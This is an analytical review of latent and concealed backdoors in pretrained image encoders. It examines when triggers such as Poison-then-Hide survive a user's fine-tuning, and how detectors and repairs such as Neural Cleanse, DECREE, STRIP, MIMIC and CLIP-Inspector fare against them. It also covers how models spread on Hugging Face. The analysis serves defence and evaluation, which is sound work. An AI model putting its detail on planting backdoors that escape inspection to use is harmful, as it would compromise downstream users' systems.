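| SVHN | MNIST | 89.18% | 1.07% |
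| MNIST | MNIST | 99.39% | 0.04% |

The students trained on MNIST recognised a 2 almost perfectly, but the trigger had practically no effect on them. An attacker who predicts the target class correctly can still fail if his examples of it look too different from the student's.

The students in the middle row had trained on the same kind of images as the attacker's. The trigger worked on house numbers but failed on handwritten digits, so the difference in style is enough to stop the trigger from working, even without any training on MNIST. Part of the reason may be that MNIST images are mostly pure black and white. If the software keeps pixel values within their normal range, a faint trigger cannot darken a black pixel or brighten a white one, so some of the pattern would disappear.

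How well the attack transferred between datasets differed greatly between the UC Merced and MNIST experiments, and no experiment tested cases between these two results. Jin and colleagues report feature distances for the two aerial datasets but not for the two digit datasets, and the encoders also differ. A user therefore cannot estimate their risk by measuring how far their own data are from a likely surrogate dataset. Adding noise to UC Merced images gives a rough idea of how the attack weakens. At a noise level that reduced clean accuracy from 89.50% to 74.13%, the attack success rate fell from 93.88% to 36.27%.

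The backdoor can also fail if the attacker's surrogate data overlaps with the student's. If both come from the same public dataset, the student may train on clean, correctly labelled copies of the images the attacker poisoned. On RESISC, the flip rate was 99.64% when the student's training data included none of these images and zero when it included all of them. When it included a quarter or half of them, the average was between 45% and 50%, but the confidence intervals were about 49 points either way, so the backdoor must have survived well in some runs and badly in others.

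The SVHN test in the table above complicates this finding, because the flip rate was 45.22% even though the student's data included the attacker's surrogate images. The poisoned images were a small part of a pool of about 600,000, so their clean copies may have had too little influence on the student's training to erase the backdoor.

### Learning the ordinary task

Jin and colleagues tested whether learning the future task protects the backdoor by saving copies of a ResNet-50 encoder at different points while it learned RESISC and the backdoor together. The encoder learned the backdoor first, with the trigger already working more than 90% of the time when clean accuracy was only about 20%. After fine-tuning, the trigger worked more often in students made from copies that had learned the ordinary task better, with a correlation of 0.541.

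They conclude that learning the ordinary task is necessary for their attack, but the correlation is not strong enough evidence for that. Its square is 0.29, so accuracy on the task accounts for less than a third of the variation in success. The copies with higher accuracy had also trained for longer, which may have strengthened the backdoor in ways that a success rate already above 90% could not show. Several copies came from each training run, so they are not independent observations, and the reported p-value of about 0.001 is probably too low. A better test would train encoders for the same length of time with and without the ordinary task.

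The earlier attacks give reason to doubt that the requirement is general. On Camelyon17, the ResNet-50 encoder attacked with FAB had an accuracy of 51.84% before the student's training, hardly better than guessing between two classes, yet the trigger succeeded 97.42% of the time afterwards. On SVHN, FAB's accuracy beforehand was 11.93%, also close to guessing, and its later success rate was 52.33%, similar to that of Poison-then-Hide. But low accuracy does not prove that an encoder lacks useful features. The Poison-then-Hide encoder's accuracy on RESISC fell from 92.21% during construction to 2.09% at release, although the student presumably still benefits from what the encoder had learned.

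There is stronger evidence that learning the task does not by itself make the trigger work in students. An encoder attacked with Hibernated Backdoor reached 68.12% accuracy on RESISC before release, but the trigger worked only 12.30% of the time in its students. Among saved copies of that encoder, higher accuracy went with slightly lower trigger success (correlation −0.457).

The choice of trigger also matters. Jin and colleagues repeated their attack on RESISC with three other triggers, one computed as in the 2019 attack, one made of random noise and one with a wave pattern. These triggers could work well while the attacker was training the encoder, but the student's fine-tuning largely erased their effect. Only the trigger chosen against simulated students still had a high success rate. Using a single simulated student gave unreliable results, and using poorly trained ones weakened the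 attack. This supports the idea that the attacker has to anticipate how the user's training will change the encoder.

### What the conditional bounds prove

Jin and colleagues also derive a condition under which success on a simulated student carries over to the real one. Suppose the weights of the two students are a distance d_0 apart at the start and d_T apart after T training steps. Let ρ be the largest difference between the gradients that the two sets of training data produce at the same weights. With η as the learning rate and β as the limit on how fast the gradient changes, as in their bound on weight movement,

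d_T ≤ (1 + ηβ)^T · d_0 + (ρ/β) · ((1 + ηβ)^T − 1)

Each step multiplies the existing distance by at most 1 + ηβ and adds at most ηρ.

Now suppose the simulated student gives y_t a score at least κ higher than any other class on a triggered image. If C limits how much the scores can change per unit of change in the weights, the real student also chooses y_t whenever

κ > √2 · C · d_T

The factor √2 appears because κ is a difference between two scores, and both can change.

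This makes the requirement that surrogate data resemble the student's more precise. If training on the two datasets moves the weights in the same directions, ρ is small. Shared class names do not guarantee this. SVHN and MNIST, for example, both contain the same ten digits but may well produce very different gradients.

The condition is hard to use for prediction because the bound grows so quickly. If ηβ is 0.01, the first term reaches about 21,000 times the initial distance after 1,000 steps. The students may stay much closer together than the bound allows. Jin and colleagues do not report measured values of ρ, β or C, so readers cannot use the condition to work out whether any of the tested students should have inherited the backdoor.

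They also show that adding the trigger to an image does not change the released teacher's prediction if the top-scoring class for the clean image leads by more than the trigger can change the scores. This guarantee covers only predictions on such images, so an inspection could still find the backdoor.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds do not explain why clean fine-tuning restores a response that the attacker has suppressed. An explanation would need to show how gradients from clean images raise the score of y_t on triggered ones. In Hibernated Backdoor, the attacker trains for a connection between the gradients on clean and triggered images, but Poison-then-Hide has no such objective. Suppression may mainly change the later layers, and the student's training may undo those changes while leaving enough of the trigger's effect on earlier features to restore the response. Comparing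 triggered features layer by layer before suppression, at release and after fine-tuning would test this.

Small changes to the encoder cannot fully explain why the backdoor survived. Training on Camelyon17 reduced the ResNet-50 student's accuracy on ImageNet, the teacher's original task, from 75.74% to 0.14%, which is close to chance for 1,000 classes. The trigger still succeeded 97.78% of the time.

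### Unknown tasks and independent tests

In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also simulate the user's fine-tuning on substitute data and optimise the trigger and the teacher together. They report that fine-tuning activates the backdoor across diverse datasets and fine-tuning methods. They criticise earlier attacks for relying on knowledge of the student's data and claim that their own attack works on unknown tasks.

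That would remove the main restriction on Poison-then-Hide, but the two claims may concern different goals. An attacker who knows nothing about a future task cannot choose one of its classes by meaning. He could aim for a position in the student's list of outputs, or for any wrong answer. To arrange in advance for a face-recognition system to identify him as a particular person, he would need to know at least that the person will be one of its classes and what that person looks like.

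No one seems to have independently replicated Poison-then-Hide. Jin and colleagues have released their code but not the backdoored models. In the most informative replication, one group would choose surrogate data from a short description of the task, while another group assembled the student's data separately. In the published tests, the same researchers chose both datasets, and for UC Merced they knew that the two datasets shared a class that looked much the same in each.

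## Inspection and repair tests on teachers and students

Yao and colleagues argue that examining a downloaded teacher before building on it would not help. In their introduction they write that a latent backdoor "cannot be detected by any testing on the teacher model", because it targets no label that the teacher has. They make weaker claims elsewhere in the preprint. When they list the attack's advantages, they say only that existing methods that scan labels will miss it, and in their conclusion they call infected teachers "nearly impossible" to identify. They report defence experiments only on students.

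The claim about "any testing" is too strong. The first K_t layers of an infected teacher, unlike those of a clean one, turn triggered images into features close to φ. A test that examined these features on triggered images would therefore tell the two teachers apart, but this is difficult in practice because an inspector knows neither the trigger nor y_t.

### Accuracy tests on the teacher

Gao and colleagues explain that clean accuracy cannot reveal a backdoor because the backdoor has no effect without the trigger. This assumes that the attacker has preserved the model's normal behaviour. With a latent backdoor, that does not happen automatically, because the restored classification layer no longer matches the teacher's changed features. The main text of the 2019 preprint does not report the released teacher's accuracy on its original task. Gao and colleagues say that the teacher works as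 well as a clean one after its last layer is trained further, but they give no figure either.

Jin and colleagues prepared ResNet-50 teachers for RESISC and Camelyon17 using their own version of the attack. They report how well each released teacher still classified ImageNet photographs.

| Attack | ImageNet accuracy, teacher prepared for RESISC | ImageNet accuracy, teacher prepared for Camelyon17 |
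|---|---|---|
| Hibernated Backdoor | 78.27% | 65.48% |
| Latent backdoor | 74.05% | 63.76% |
| FAB | 73.67% | 30.39% |
| Poison-then-Hide | 75.58% | 75.74% |

All these teachers started from the same public weights. Since an attack is unlikely to improve a model, the clean original probably scored at least 78%. If so, the latent backdoor lowered accuracy by about 4 points in one case and 14 in the other. A user who compared the second teacher's accuracy with the original's published accuracy would have noticed a problem. In the 2019 face task, the infected teacher's student lost 5.6 points of accuracy, so the teacher may well have lost accuracy too.

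A teacher's accuracy does not show whether it has a backdoor, because careless retraining could also lower accuracy and backdoored teachers can score normally. The Poison-then-Hide teachers stayed above 75% in both cases, and the CLIP teachers carrying the same backdoor scored 85.64% and 85.80%.

### Trigger inversion and the missing label

Neural Cleanse, which all four developers of the latent backdoor had helped to write, searches for a small pattern that pushes images into a given class, and repeats this for every class. The result for class c is the size s_c of the smallest pattern it found. A backdoored class should need an unusually small pattern because the attacker has already built a shortcut to it. The anomaly index measures how unusual a class is:

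a_c = |s_c − median size| ÷ MAD

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the sizes from their median. If the median pattern covers 100 pixels and the MAD is 10, a class that needs 40 pixels has an index of 6. Pang and colleagues treat an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

The teacher has no output for the target class y_t, so Neural Cleanse cannot compute a trigger size for it. Yao and colleagues therefore conclude that the method "cannot be applied to a Teacher model", and Gao and colleagues give the same reason for its failure. An inspector can still run the method on the teacher, but only for the classes the teacher has.

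The face teacher would need 2,622 searches, one for each class. Pang and colleagues timed Neural Cleanse at about 1,800 seconds per model. If that figure is for one of their ten-class models, each class took three minutes, and 2,622 classes would take about five and a half days on the same graphics processor, or longer with larger images. An index of 2 would also be too low a threshold. If the sizes followed a normal distribution and the MAD were scaled to match its standard deviation, about 60 ordinary classes would fall that far below the median by chance.

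### The feature-collapse argument

Such a scan might still find the backdoor through a class that the attacker never chose. The restored teacher, like a student without y_t, should tend to give all triggered images the same label, because their features gather around φ. In the example of the doctoral student, if the teacher assigns the region around her supervisor's features to a film star, the trigger makes it identify almost anyone as that film star. Neural Cleanse looks for this kind of pattern, and an inspector could find it without knowing about the supervisor.

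The argument is weaker for a teacher with many classes. With 2,622 celebrities, φ may lie close to several class boundaries, so triggered images could be split among a handful of classes, and no single class would have a very small pattern. An inspector can avoid this problem by ignoring labels and searching for a pattern that makes the features of different images alike.

DECREE, a detector for pretrained encoders, does this. It starts from a set of clean images and adjusts a mask and a pattern until the stamped images have nearly the same features, while keeping the mask small. Any model's features will coincide if the pattern covers the whole image, because all the inputs are then identical. The evidence of a backdoor is that a small pattern is enough. In the version that Jin and colleagues ran, the average cosine similarity between the images' features had to reach 0.99, and the detector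 reported a backdoor if the mask covered less than 10% of the image. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and is 1 when they point in the same direction.)

We can work out when the trigger of a latent backdoor would meet this condition. Suppose every triggered image's features lie within a distance e of φ, and e is smaller than ‖φ‖, the length of φ. The angle between any such feature vector and φ is then at most arcsin(e/‖φ‖), so the angle between two of them is at most twice that. For two triggered images with features h₁ and h₂, this gives

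cos(h₁, h₂) ≥ cos(2 arcsin(e/‖φ‖)) = 1 − 2(e/‖φ‖)²

The right-hand side is at least 0.99 when e is no more than about 7% of ‖φ‖. The trigger in the controlled 2019 experiments covered 4% of the image, under the 10% limit. If the attacker's training brought triggered images that close to φ, the trigger would count as evidence of a backdoor under these settings. DECREE examines the encoder's final features. In the digit and iris students, these are the output of layer K_t, but in the face student, one more layer follows K_t and could spread the features out again.

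The calculation does not show that the search would succeed. The search might miss the trigger or find equally small patterns in clean models. Gao and colleagues use the term "ghost" backdoor for the universal adversarial patch, a pattern that fools a model on many inputs although nobody planted it. An inspector therefore needs clean models of the same architecture for comparison.

The feature-collapse argument is an inference from how the attack works. Jin and colleagues ran DECREE on their own attack, which uses a different kind of trigger. A direct test would prepare several teachers with latent backdoors and several clean ones, retrain the clean ones on the same surrogate data, and run the search at each layer without knowledge of K_t. The share of teachers flagged in each group would show whether inspecting the teacher alone can work.

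### The 2019 tests on students

A student with y_t among its classes has the label that Neural Cleanse needs. Yao and colleagues ran the method on an infected face-recognition student and found that the recovered pattern differed greatly from the true trigger, whereas the two usually look alike with ordinary backdoors. Their explanation is that a search from pixels to final labels cannot detect a manipulation that ends at an intermediate layer.

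That explanation is incomplete. In a student with an active backdoor, the trigger affects the final label, so the true trigger is one valid answer to the search. The search may have found a different one, because any small pattern that moves images into the region for y_t is also valid. A search that recovers the wrong pattern can still detect the backdoor, since detection depends on the anomaly index of y_t, which the main text of the preprint does not give.

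Yao and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor without first detecting it. They used Fine-Pruning, which deletes the neurons that contribute least on clean images and then retrains the model to recover its accuracy. The attack's success rate began to fall only after they deleted 25% of the neurons, and by the end the student's accuracy was below 11.5%. The attack makes triggered images imitate the features of y_t, so they probably rely on many neurons that the student also needs for clean images.

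Another defence blurs each image before the student classifies it, to try to disrupt the trigger's computed pattern. Blurring reduced the attack's success rate faster than the student's accuracy, but enough blurring to bring the success rate below 20% also brought accuracy below 65%. The researchers describe blurring only the images given to the finished student. A student also trained on blurred images might lose less accuracy, but the trigger might then survive more blurring too.

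The only defence that worked was retraining more layers, which reduced the attack's success rate to 0% once the retraining included a layer before K_t. Its effect on accuracy varies greatly between tasks. In the 2018 comparison by Wang and colleagues, full fine-tuning worked best for the flower student but lowered the face student's accuracy by more than 22 points. Even so, that face student would have been more accurate than the one defended by blurring.

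Retraining earlier layers is least practical as a defence for users with little data, such as a few photographs of each employee, although Gao and colleagues say it is not uncommon in practice. It does not always remove a backdoor, since the latent backdoor survived full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and Poison-then-Hide often survives it on new tasks.

### Comparisons on CIFAR-10

Pang and colleagues tested more defences against the latent backdoor, using models that had the target class, y_t, from the start. Their results therefore apply to live backdoors, as in a student, and cannot show whether an inspector could detect a backdoor in a teacher that lacks y_t. The table gives the attack's success rate after each repair or change to the input, calculated from the reductions they report. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 100% of the time and clean accuracy was 95.5%.

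| Defence | Attack success afterwards | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging predictions over noisy copies of the image | 100.0% | −0.3 points |
| Shrinking and re-enlarging the image | 95.9% | −4.3 |
| Rebuilding the image with an autoencoder | 57.4% | −11.4 |
| Fine-Pruning | 72.4% | −0.2 |
| Adversarial retraining | 9.9% | −10.9 |

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. Adversarial retraining teaches the model to keep its answer when an image is changed slightly to mislead it. It was the only defence in this table that reduced the attack's success rate to 10%, the rate expected with ten classes if the trigger has no effect. It also lowered a clean model's accuracy by 11.1 points, so a user who applied it as a precaution would lose accuracy even if there was no backdoor.

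Fine-Pruning reduced accuracy only slightly in this test but left most of the backdoor in place. It lowered the attack success rate by 82.9 points for *BadNets* but only 27.6 for the latent backdoor. Pang and colleagues attribute the difference to the latent backdoor using all the neurons, while some other attacks concentrate on a selected few. Accuracy fell far less than in Yao and colleagues' test. The two groups may have deleted different shares of the neurons, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images for recovering accuracy, compared with about 6,000 for the face student.

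The inspection results are less clear. The next table compares the latent backdoor with *BadNets*, each with a nine-pixel trigger. The overlap is the number of pixels in both the recovered and true triggers, divided by the number in at least one of them.

| Inspection method | Anomaly index, latent | Anomaly index, *BadNets* | Size of recovered trigger, latent | Overlap, latent | Overlap, *BadNets* |
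|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 2.12 | 3.08 | 7.52 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| TABOR | 2.01 | 3.26 | 7.65 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| ABS | 2.88 | 3.02 | 17.29 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| DeepInspect | 0.21 | 0.54 | 20.17 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| NeuronInspect | 0.86 | 1.28 | none recovered | none | none |

TABOR refines Neural Cleanse, and DeepInspect uses a second network to generate candidate triggers. ABS looks for single neurons that strongly raise the score of one class. NeuronInspect compares heat maps of the image regions that influence a model's predictions.

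Neural Cleanse gave models infected with the latent backdoor a mean anomaly index just above the threshold of 2, with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the values were normally distributed, it would have missed about a quarter of the infected models, and TABOR would have missed nearly half. ABS separated the infected models from the threshold more clearly, with a mean of 2.88 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Pang and colleagues do not list the indices of clean models alongside these, so the table does not show how many false alarms this threshold would cause.

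The recovered triggers agree with what Yao and colleagues saw. Neural Cleanse found a pattern that overlapped the true trigger much less for the latent backdoor than for *BadNets*. But the latent backdoor's pattern was smaller than the true trigger and still gave the target class an anomaly index above 2. The method can therefore narrowly detect a latent backdoor while recovering the wrong trigger.

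### Screening inputs while the student is in use

Scanning a student's training data cannot reveal a live backdoor, because the data contain no triggers. Yao and colleagues write that scanning test inputs cannot reveal one either, but the attacker has to show the student a triggered image to use the backdoor, and a system can screen images as they arrive.

STRIP, one such filter, blends the incoming image with clean ones and checks how much the student's predictions vary. An ordinary image loses its influence in the blend, so the predictions become uncertain. A strong trigger keeps forcing the same class, so STRIP flags images whose predictions stay consistent. Pang and colleagues set STRIP to reject 5% of clean images and found that it caught 91% of images with the latent backdoor's trigger but only 7% of those with the *BadNets* trigger. The first figure had a standard deviation of 20 points,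 so STRIP must have worked much better on some models than on others. NEO, a filter that covers parts of the image to see whether the prediction changes, caught 29% for each trigger.

The latent backdoor works because its trigger dominates the features of any image, including a blend, and this also seems to be why STRIP can detect it. However, a building with 1,000 legitimate entries a day would get about 50 false alarms, and the result comes from a known attack that made no attempt to avoid the filter. When Pang and colleagues adapted a different attack to each of four defences, including STRIP and ABS, all four performed much worse. Detection rates against an unmodified attack are therefore best read as upper estimates.

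### Detectors against Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and DECREE on ResNet-50 models with their own backdoor, before and after fine-tuning on RESISC.

| Detector | Clean models flagged | Released teachers flagged | Fine-tuned students flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| DECREE | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The single detection was probably an accident, because the attacker's class, number 28, was not among the five that Neural Cleanse ranked as most suspicious (20, 21, 18, 14 and 43).

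Neural Cleanse's failure on the released teachers is not surprising, since the trigger made those models choose the target class only 0.01% of the time. The trigger usually worked in the students, but Neural Cleanse still did not identify it. The tests used few models, and a detector that flags none out of five could still have a true detection rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

DECREE's result is weak evidence of how it would perform on the 2019 attack. DECREE searches for a compact pattern that makes features collapse, whereas the Poison-then-Hide trigger can cover the whole image and is chosen by the attacker for its effect on labels. The recovered mask showed no clear trigger location, as expected if there was none. The opaque square used as the trigger in the 2019 experiments fits DECREE's assumptions much better.

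DeDe, a detector from 2025, screens inputs instead of models. It trains a decoder to reconstruct clean images from their features and rejects inputs that the decoder reconstructs badly. DeDe reduced the attack's success from 87.05% to 17.68% with ResNet-50 and from 53.42% to 6.97% with CLIP, but it accepted only 21.19% of clean images with ResNet-50 and 11.08% with CLIP.

If the lower success rates count rejected images as failed attacks, we can calculate how many triggered images DeDe accepted. With ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on 95.56% of accepted triggered images. Dividing the lower success rate, 17.68%, by 95.56% shows that DeDe accepted roughly 19% of triggered images, compared with 21% of clean ones. The same calculation for CLIP gives about 11% for both, so the filter rejected images almost regardless of whether they had the trigger.

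### Backdoors that return after repair

A low success rate immediately after a repair can be misleading. Jin and colleagues applied Fine-Pruning both before and after the student's training. When they pruned a released teacher, the trigger succeeded only 0.16% of the time, but the trigger had already been inactive before pruning. After clean fine-tuning, it succeeded 60.46% of the time, less than the 87.05% without pruning but still often enough to be useful to an attacker.

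Pruning a finished student reduced the attack's success rate to 20.13%, but it also reduced the student's accuracy from 92.87% to 61.69%. That accuracy is too low for practical use, so a user would naturally train the student further on clean data. Doing so restored accuracy to 92.38% but raised the attack's success rate to 47.63%. Pruning had evidently weakened the backdoor but left enough of it for further training to strengthen it again.

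MIMIC, published in 2025, trains a new copy of the suspect encoder, guided by a reference encoder that the user believes is clean. Jin and colleagues tried both a truly clean encoder and a pruned version of the suspect one as the reference.

| Model repaired | Reference encoder | Success after MIMIC | Success after further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released teacher | Truly clean | 0.33% | 19.93% |
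| Released teacher | Pruned | 3.80% | 47.49% |
| Fine-tuned student | Truly clean | 0.33% | 6.70% |
| Fine-tuned student | Pruned | 2.89% | 25.06% |

In the best result, the attack still succeeded at three times the 2.2% rate expected from an inert trigger with 45 classes, though the confidence interval of ±5.48 points includes that rate. This repair also required a clean encoder, which a user could instead use to build the student. The pruned reference is more realistic, but with it the backdoor returned at between 25% and 47% on average, with wide variation between runs. The comparison leaves out clean accuracy, so it does not show how the initial reductions affected it. A rate of 0.33%, below what an inert trigger would produce, may mean that the repaired model was no longer classifying normally.

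MARTINI, a 2026 method that reconstructs triggers and retrains the model to ignore them, failed to remove the backdoor even before further fine-tuning. Accuracy fell from 92.21% to 61.97%, while the attack's success rate stayed above 99%. After fine-tuning on clean data, accuracy was 91.83% and the attack's success rate was 81.50%. According to the appendix, MARTINI started from a fine-tuned student, but the accuracy and attack success rate listed for that model match those of the encoder before the attacker concealed the backdoor. If MARTINI was run on that encoder, these results are for a model that no user would have received.

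CLIP-Inspector, also from 2026, did much better. It was designed for CLIP models that users adapt by learning a text prompt, and it searches for triggers using images from outside the model's task. Jin and colleagues adapted it to models with every layer retrained. It flagged all five CLIP models, and the repair reduced the true trigger's success rate to 2.15%, about the same as an inert trigger's. Clean accuracy was 95.07%, compared with 95.10% for unrepaired students.

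This is the best evidence so far that a defender can find and remove a backdoor built to survive full fine-tuning, but its scope is narrow. The five models' accuracy suggests that they were students, because the released CLIP teachers scored only 2.27% on RESISC. The test therefore probably does not show that a defender can detect the backdoor in a teacher alone. Jin and colleagues report no results for clean CLIP models, so we cannot tell whether the detector would flag those too. They also do not report fine-tuning the models again after the repair, which is when the backdoor returned in the tests of Fine-Pruning and MIMIC.

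### An adequate evaluation

An evaluator should first adapt the teacher to the classes that its user intends to recognise, with the same frozen layers and length of training as the user plans and a similar amount of data. The resulting student will have the label that a latent backdoor lacks in the teacher, and a concealed backdoor may become active. The evaluator should also train a second student on the same data from an independently obtained teacher. Comparing the two students would reveal a loss of accuracy like that of the 2019 face student, and would show how small a recovered pattern must be to count as unusual.

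The evaluator should then inspect the student's labels and internal features. In a research test, where the trigger is known, the main result should be the flip rate for y_t. The evaluator should also count every image whose label changes, since the flip rate misses moves into other classes. A user does not know the trigger and can only measure the effects of recovered patterns. If none of them has a strong effect, the search may have missed the trigger, so the evaluator should report how often the same search found known backdoors in comparable models and how often it flagged clean ones.

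After any repair, the evaluator should fine-tune the student again on clean data and repeat the measurements. This fine-tuning should involve at least as much training as the user might later do, for example when adding new employees.

The report should also list the classes and layer settings that the evaluator tried. A test with a company's 65 current employees covers only backdoors aimed at those people. If the company hires someone new, the student gains an untested class, and the frozen layers may already contain a backdoor aimed at that person. Evaluators can add likely future classes, such as the candidates in an election, if they can identify them and obtain their photographs. A feature-level search does not need a list of classes, but until someone has measured how reliably it finds latent backdoors, a negative result cannot replace testing the new class when it is added.

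## How pretrained models are shared and adapted in practice

The 2019 attack works only if the victim builds on the attacker's copy of a teacher, leaves at least its first K_t layers unchanged, and adds the target class. Surveys of public model collections show how much people build on strangers' models and give some idea of how much of each model they retrain. Nobody can measure how often users add the target class, because only the attacker knows which class it is.

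### Who downloads whose models

For a 2018 paper, Ji and colleagues searched the README files of GitHub repositories active in 2016 for machine-learning terms and found 16,167 projects. Of these, 2,220 (13.7%) used at least one of five popular image models, most often VGG, the family that includes the 2019 face teacher. The share was presumably higher among image projects, since the total includes projects unrelated to images. But the 2,220 may include projects that borrowed only a network's design and trained it from scratch, and a backdoor in the published weights could not affect those.

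Much of this sharing now happens on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models there from June 2020 to August 2025. Before late 2022, models from Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Among models created in the last year of the study, those from unaffiliated individuals accounted for 33.8% of downloads, and those from online communities and international organisations for another 23.8%.

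An unknown publisher can therefore reach many users. One individual's account, Bingsu, had 5.3% of downloads over the whole period, compared with 4.6% for Facebook and 3.6% for OpenAI, counting only downloads within a year of a model's creation. Nearly half of Bingsu's share came from "yolo-world-mirror", which, as the name suggests, is a copy of a model developed elsewhere. An attacker could distribute an altered teacher by publishing a copy in the same way. Download figures overstate the exposure, though, because they include people who run a model as it is and never add a class to it.

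Users may also inherit a backdoor from a teacher they have never heard of. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped the family trees of models on Hugging Face, where one IBM language model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. They counted 191,072 pairs of a parent and a model fine-tuned from it, and 40,922 chains of grandparent, parent and child. Since each model in these trees has only one parent, about 21% of the fine-tuned models came from a model that was itself fine-tuned from another. A latent backdoor would pass down such a chain as long as every generation kept the first K_t layers unchanged.

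Long chains also make things harder for the attacker, who relies on the teacher's documentation to recommend which layers to freeze. Laufer and colleagues found that a child's model card, the page that describes a model, is on average about half as long as its parent's, so the recommendation could easily be dropped from later cards.

### Which layers users retrain

The current version of Facebook's *Transfer Learning for Computer Vision Tutorial* (Chilamkurthy, 2017) teaches both retraining only the last layer and fine-tuning the whole model, without recommending either. This only partly matches the description by Yao and colleagues (2019), who cited tutorials from Google and Facebook as advising users to retrain only the last layer. The tutorial's example student model distinguishes ants from bees and is trained on about 120 images of each. In the run shown, the student reached 94.8% accuracy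 with only the last layer retrained and 92.8% with every layer retrained, a difference of three images in a validation set of 153.

This small example weakens the argument in Yao's dissertation that users with little data will leave most layers frozen. Full fine-tuning on about 240 images did almost no harm here, unlike in Wang and colleagues' face student. The ant and bee images come from ImageNet, which the teacher was trained on, so the teacher's features probably needed little change. A user whose classes are unlike those in the teacher's training data might do worse.

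The tutorial's image preparation would also interfere with the original trigger. Before classification, it scales each image to make the shorter side 256 pixels, then keeps the central 224 by 224 pixels. In the controlled experiments, the trigger was a square in the bottom right corner covering 4% of the image. On a square image of 256 pixels, the trigger would be about 51 pixels wide, and the crop would remove 16 pixels from its right and bottom edges, leaving less than half its area. An attacker who expected this could put the trigger nearer the centre.

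More recent advice on large image encoders favours freezing much more clearly. Meta (2023) said its DINOv2 encoder needs no fine-tuning and that its features can go straight into a linear classifier. According to a reposted copy of the encoder's *MODEL CARD*, fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by 2%, but users should try it only as "a very last step". Meta's *DINOv3* (2025) also tells users to leave the encoder frozen and train "lightweight adapters" on top of it. Unlike LoRA matrices inside the encoder, these adapters don't change its features. A student built this way meets the lemma's condition on frozen layers wherever in the encoder the attacker injected the trigger.

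Meta also gives a reason to freeze the encoder that is unrelated to scarce data. If several applications use the same frozen encoder, a device can process each image once and pass the features to all of them. A user who retrained the encoder for one application would lose that saving. If the shared encoder were infected, every application using it would be exposed, although the attacker's target class would matter only to applications that have that class. Some applications have no classes, such as the World Resources Institute's use of DINOv3 to estimate the height of tree canopies, and the 2019 experiments don't show how a trigger would affect such an estimate.

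Advice for other encoders is less uniform. NVIDIA's *TAO Commercial Pretrained NV-Dinov2 Model* offers its own version of DINOv2 as a backbone for classification and as a starting point for transfer learning, which allows for retraining the encoder. For CLIP, the experiments in *MERGETUNE* (2026) are one example of research practice. The researchers start from methods such as CoOp, which learns the wording of a text prompt and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, when they have few images per class. They use either a new linear layer or full fine-tuning when they have many.

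CLIP also makes it less clear which classes a teacher lacks, because it classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions. An inspector could test a CLIP teacher for a "parking lot" backdoor by entering those words as a description, without building a student. This test would not work if the backdoor targeted a private individual whose name CLIP has never learned to connect with a face.

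*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025) examined about 63,000 documented models on Hugging Face. It reports that discriminative vision models, which include image classifiers, "almost exclusively use full fine-tuning", which updates every layer, while most image generators use adapters such as LoRA. If this pattern held for all students, the 2019 attack would rarely have the frozen layers it depends on.

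Hugging Face's tags record that one model is a fine-tuned version of another, but not how many layers the user froze. If Horwitz and colleagues relied on these tags, some of the models they count as fully fine-tuned may have been trained with their early layers frozen.

Frozen-encoder students are also easy to miss in a survey of uploaded weights. The satellite-image model *betaearth-dinov3-vitl16* has 304 million weights, but its developers uploaded only the 2.1 million they had trained. The software fetches the frozen DINOv3 encoder when it runs. A survey would therefore find less than 1% of this student's weights and might not link it to DINOv3. Companies' face-recognition systems are even less likely to appear in a survey, because few companies would publish a model that recognises their employees.

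We therefore don't know how many students meet the lemma's condition. The published models suggest that few image classifiers on Hugging Face meet it, while Meta's guidance suggests that students built on DINOv2 and DINOv3 normally do. The 2019 experiments used older networks, so to test the attack on newer ones, someone would need to plant a latent backdoor in a DINOv3-style encoder and measure the flip rate in students built as Meta recommends.

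### Malicious files and backdoored weights

Attackers have used Hugging Face to distribute harmful files. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) cites a March 2024 report by the news site Ars Technica that the platform had hosted code that "backdoored user devices". A backdoor in this sense gives an attacker access to a computer and doesn't depend on what the model predicts. Some model files can contain program code, which may create such a backdoor on the computer of anyone who loads the file.

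*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a test of whether Hugging Face's scanners would catch model files that opened a command shell when loaded. The researchers uploaded the files with Hugging Face's permission. A latent backdoor needs no such code because it consists of ordinary weights. It would therefore work equally well in a file format that cannot hold code, and a scanner that looks for suspicious instructions would not detect it.

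Detectors that examine a model's weights have so far been demonstrated only in the laboratory. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) presents a scanner for language models that was tested on 22 models during its development. It classified four of the five backdoored models as "backdoored", and the fifth and all 17 clean models as "suspicious". The "suspicious" label doesn't help in choosing between models, because every clean model received it.

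The first label produced no false alarms on 17 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. According to Horwitz and colleagues, more than 100,000 models are added to Hugging Face each month. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would therefore flag about 1,000 clean models a month.

Researchers made all the latent backdoors described in the preceding sections, and none of their studies reports finding one in a model that someone else had released. The lack of reports is weak evidence that none exist. A case could be reported only if a user added the target class, the attacker used the trigger, and the user then noticed the error, suspected the teacher and found the trigger. If a door-access system admits the wrong person once, that looks like an ordinary mistake, and inspecting the teacher may reveal nothing because the teacher has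 no label for the target class.

A simple calculation shows how little the silence tells us. If N infected teachers are in circulation and each has an independent chance p of being discovered and reported, the probability of no reports at all is

(1 − p)^N

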